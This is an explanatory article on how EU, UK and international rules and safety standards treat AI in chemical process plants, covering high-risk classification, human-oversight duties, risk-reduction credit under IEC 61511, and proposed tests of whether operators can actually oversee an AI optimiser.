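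The reactor's optimiser would probably fall outside this definition even if it ran a unit in the gas supply. A false purity reading spoils product, and the highest set point the optimiser can choose is 22 degrees below the trip temperature. A model that moves the cooling valve directly is harder to classify, because its failure could overheat the reactor, but the safety instrumented system should then stop the reaction. The regulation does not specify whether a failure "endangers" anyone when a separate system should prevent the harm.

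An AI supervisor may qualify as high-risk more easily than the model it watches. A supervisor sold to protect people from a failing model has a safety purpose by definition, while the model may only be meant to save steam. But the supplier determines the intended purpose, so it could describe the same software as a quality-control tool. That would keep the software out of the high-risk class unless its failure would endanger somebody, so suppliers have a reason to understate what their software does.

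Guidance on these borderline cases is unsettled. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that draft guidelines from May 2026 require AI in critical infrastructure to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and exclude functions that only inform or optimise. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and predate the new definition.

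A plant can also take on the supplier's duties if it buys an energy-saving optimiser and starts using it as a safety component in a listed sector. The original supplier must then hand over documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. A plant should check for that clause before signing the contract.

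### What the supplier must build and the plant must do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. They must enable the person in charge to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
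- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure

The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is the easiest to meet without changing anything in practice. A warning in the manual would probably have no more effect than the researchers' instructions had in the AutoCAMS experiments.

For many processes, the stop requirement means that the supplier has to provide a working fallback as well as a way to switch off the AI. A button that only freezes the reactor's set point would halt the optimiser but leave its error in the set point.

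Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the plant. The plant must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the plant has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell workers and their representatives about the system before introducing it.

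The plant must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The reactor's purity sensor belongs to the plant, so calibrating it would arguably become part of the plant's legal duty. The plant must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. At one failure per 1,000 hours, six months would include only about four failures, so an engineer who wants to study how operators respond should keep the logs much longer.

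A company that develops its own high-risk model has both sets of duties. For AI systems outside the high-risk class, the Omnibus keeps a weaker rule on AI literacy. Suppliers and plants must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Dates, machinery and systems already running

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the original date of August 2026.

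Many plants may not have to meet these duties until much later, if at all. The rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. An optimiser installed in 2026 could therefore run for decades without meeting Article 14. Neither the amended article nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining, so it is unclear whether a plant that retrains its model every few months keeps the exemption.

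The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers machinery such as compressors and industrial robots, into a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and machinery law.

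The requirements that the Commission has to carry over include human oversight under Article 14, quality management, logging and incident reporting. They do not include Article 26, under which the plant using an AI system must assign somebody competent to oversee it. A manufacturer will therefore have to build a machine that a person can oversee, but any duty on the buyer to provide a competent overseer will have to come from general workplace safety law. Pressure equipment stays under the AI Act itself, so a single production line could contain AI components under two regimes.

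### Britain's general duty

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets goals without prescribing how to reach them and so applies to any technology. Anyone whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". In British law, this means taking a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE says it wants AI risk to stop being novel, so that companies manage it like any other risk.

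This approach covers the invented reactor, which the EU's high-risk rules probably do not, and nobody has to decide what counts as a safety component. It also does not favour human oversight over other precautions. If a fixed limit on the set point removes more risk than an operator watching a screen, the plant should install the limit. The drawback is that a plant has little to compare its precautions with. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI.

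Research has produced few public answers so far. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the project Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments (SAFEHAZ), led by Martin Thomson and Richard Waine of HSE's research centre and a partner, Emlyn Square. The grants were worth up to £200,000 each. HSE now lists institute-supported research on AI in process safety as completed. This is probably the same project under another name. HSE's summary gives no findings.

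*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes adapting traditional risk assessment to AI-driven autonomous systems. Chambers works in HSE's science division, but the proposal is not HSE policy. HSE also plans a study, ThinkSHARP, of how leaving mental work to AI affects human performance in major-hazard industries. Its results could matter more for oversight than another list of principles, because the legal test depends on how much risk a precaution removes.

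### Advice for control systems

Cybersecurity agencies have given some of the most specific advice on AI in control systems. CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia produced *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with American partners and agencies in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The NSA (2025), one of the American partners, announced the document on 3 December 2025. It is guidance, so plants have no legal duty to follow it.

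The agencies say people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. For AI that only advises, they suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. In such systems, a safety threshold, a change in the plant's state or a reading from an alternative sensor should trigger human intervention. The alternative sensor is the most useful trigger for the reactor, since the drifting purity reading crosses no threshold.

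On fail-safe design, the agencies recommend that plants:

- set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to a system without AI
- provide a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control
- add the AI's failures, and how to bypass or replace it, to safety and incident procedures
- train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses

The guidance also recommends knowing how often the system raises false alarms compared with how often real problems occur. When failures are much rarer than false alarms, most flags are false. One of the guidance's examples is a simple AI supervisor that uses statistical process control to look for outliers in the output of a model that predicts equipment downtime.

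Another example shows how easily a plant can leave oversight out of its targets. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It counts the project as a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. It also wants few false alarms, but no target covers missed failures or how often staff reject a wrong prediction.

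The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They mention that these models can invent answers, and they call it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources, similarly concludes that growing use of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to outpace current assurance methods. Under the agencies' advice, the acetone-plant agent could explain a fault but not replace an interlock.

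### How much credit does an AI or a person get?

Engineers decide whether a plant has enough protection by estimating how often each safeguard would fail when needed. The general standard for electronic protective systems is IEC 61508, and the process industries have their own version, IEC 61511. Both use safety integrity levels. At level 2, for example, a safety function fails between once in every 1,000 and once in every 100 times it is needed.

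Suppose that a control fault would dangerously overheat the reactor once in ten years if nothing stopped it. The operator misses or mishandles one high-temperature alarm in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100. The expected frequency of an accident is then

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm uses the thermometer that caused the control fault, the operator may get no warning and earns no credit, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years.

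A human response to an alarm can therefore count as a layer of protection, but a weak one. Analysts commonly credit it with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, and only if the alarm is independent, the required action is clear, and a trained operator has time to take it. IEC 61511 also limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction, because such systems are not built to the safety standard. An AI supervisor that runs as part of the control system would face the same limit.

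The reactor's AI supervisor would probably get no credit in a safety calculation, even if it is well worth its cost in saved product. It flags 95% of failures, and the operator averts 80% of the loss after a flag. If these figures also held for dangerous faults, the supervisor and operator together would stop 76% of them. That would reduce risk by a factor of about four, but a protection layer normally needs a factor of at least ten. To reach ten, the operator would have to deal correctly with about 95% of true flags.

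Standards make it even harder to claim credit for an AI that performs the safety function itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at level 2 and above. Developers can still use it at those levels, but they have to justify the choice. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, says that conventional safety arguments rely on showing that a system behaves predictably, and that developers build AI by methods very different from those the standards recommend. Developers therefore need other arguments for safety, and the IET says there are no generally agreed norms for good practice yet.

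The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is meant to narrow the gap. It distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it gives engineers information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

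For now, the simplest course is to keep AI out of the safety functions and claim no credit for it in the risk calculation, as Aramco appears to have done at Fadhili. The AI can still affect that calculation. If a new model causes dangerous overheating once a year instead of once in ten years, the estimated accident frequency rises tenfold, even if every safeguard works as well as before. Engineers therefore need to estimate how often the deployed model will create conditions in which the protective systems must act.

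### Oversight on paper

A plant could assign a trained operator, install a stop button and put a warning about automation bias in the manual, and still have nobody who can notice a drifting sensor. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) criticises approaches that rely too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume that meaningful human control is possible. It also finds that some assessments only test a model's predictions under laboratory-like conditions, while others are so detailed that companies would struggle to comply.

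Ringstad and colleagues, who work for the Norwegian oil company Equinor, propose fitting AI into the safety methods that oil companies already use. An AI that shuts down equipment would be a technical barrier. One that helps an operator during an alarm flood would affect how well a human barrier works. Engineers can then examine oversight as a task at a particular plant, with a time limit and a chance of failure. But the framework is an outline, and they say it still needs practical tools.

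Written duties have some value because they give an operator the authority to refuse an output and oblige the supplier to provide a stop function before the sale. But they don't include a test that a plant can fail. The table uses the reactor to suggest one for each ability in Article 14. These tests are drawn from the experiments on monitoring and automation bias, and the Act does not prescribe them.

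| Required ability | Evidence on paper | A test that the plant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and notice anomalies | Training certificate | How many injected sensor drifts do operators catch, with and without a flag? |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warning in the manual | How many wrong recommendations do they reject after a long run of correct ones? |
| Interpret the output | Explanation on the screen | Do they order the check that would expose the fault? |
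| Override the output | Override button | Does the override take effect before the product or the plant suffers harm? |
| Stop safely | Stop button | Does the process reach a safe state from the worst permitted conditions? |

A credible pass mark needs many trials. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than one failure in ten, a plant would have to inject 29 failures, and the operators would have to catch every one. This test is harsh, because operators who catch 95% of failures on average would pass it only about 23% of the time. A longer test that allows a few misses would be fairer but would take more simulator time. Pooling results from several crews would reduce the number of trials each crew needs, but good results from the other crews could mask a weak one.

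Waiting for 29 real failures of the reactor's model would take more than three years. A regulator could start smaller by requiring plants to report how many faults they injected, how many their operators caught, and how many times the operators intervened needlessly. Even a dozen trials would expose a crew that catches only half the faults, because such a crew would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of catching all twelve.
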